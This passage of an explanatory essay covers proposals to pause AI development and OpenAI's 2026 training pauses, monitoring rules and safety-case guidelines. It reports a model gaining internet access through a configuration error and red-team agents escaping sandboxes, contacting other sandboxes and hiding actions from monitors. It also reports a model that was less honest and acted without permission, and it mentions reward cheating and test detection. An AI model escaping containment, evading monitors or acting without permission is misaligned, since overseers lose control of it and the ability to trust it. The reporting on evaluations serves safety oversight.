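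A regulator would need evidence only about the next step, as in PauseAI's proposal to approve training runs individually. In the hypothetical case, the regulator would probably not let the developer go straight to superintelligence, but the same evidence might justify allowing a slightly stronger model.

Even small risks add up, however. If each step had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, 100 steps would have a combined risk of

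1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%.

To keep the total near 1 per cent, each step could carry a risk of only about 0.01 per cent. Nobody can measure the risk of a training run that precisely, so in practice somebody would have to judge whether it was "negligible". Karnofsky's approach also requires a science of AI good enough to detect early signs of dangerous abilities.

Karnofsky was unsure whether to campaign for a pause in the world as it is. A partial pause might let chips and algorithms keep improving, and progress could be faster once it ended. He was more enthusiastic about responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to pause under stated conditions, because people who disagree about the size of the risk can all support them. He saw these policies as a compromise and thought regulation would still be necessary.

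### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the closest thing to a practical trial of such conditions. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is further training in which a model receives rewards for good results. OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring.

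OpenAI's largest planned run had to wait for "more evidence of alignment", which the company hoped to get from smaller runs. It did not say how much evidence would be enough. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, the run restarted on 28 August.

OpenAI's pause was much narrower than the one FLI's letter called for. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued. OpenAI later confirmed that the pause "did not halt all research".

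One of OpenAI's new monitoring rules puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it set no date for resuming and said it would restart when it was confident in additional safeguards. It restarted on 1 October, after 11 days, but did not announce this until 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The public therefore could not examine the evidence before the company acted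 on it.

The published evidence came mainly from tests in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's research systems. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune, agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents in other sandboxes. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is useful evidence about containment, but there may still be routes that are harder to exploit or that the testers did not find. The tests also provide little evidence about what the models would do if they got out.

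On 22 October the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported vulnerabilities from a separate pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the evaluators had not verified this.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, during that month's pause, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It says full safety cases remain an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

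Under the guidelines, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating and measure whether models can tell they are being tested, with limits that would block a run. They should also attack their own sandboxes with partly trained models, keep records that nobody can alter, and install live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models.

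According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company's research lead, head of safety and chief scientist would approve a run. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff. He also wants a model's attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Without that rule, a developer could mistake good containment for good behaviour. He thinks the full set of measures would be a great improvement, but not a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

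OpenAI applied its own standards when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on honesty and had pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Yet Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI hoped to continue training from the same base model, so the poor results did not stop the underlying research. Florida's attorney general went further and asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards.

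By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from there to public release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported in December that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted industry-wide standards requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to cross an agreed capability threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded human understanding, and that society should decide how far superintelligence may surpass humans. They did not specify who would enforce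 the thresholds or what role governments would have.

They proposed basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own scores, but InfoCom reported that they came from internal code and that outsiders could not verify them. A regulator who used those scores to apply the thresholds would have to trust OpenAI's figures.
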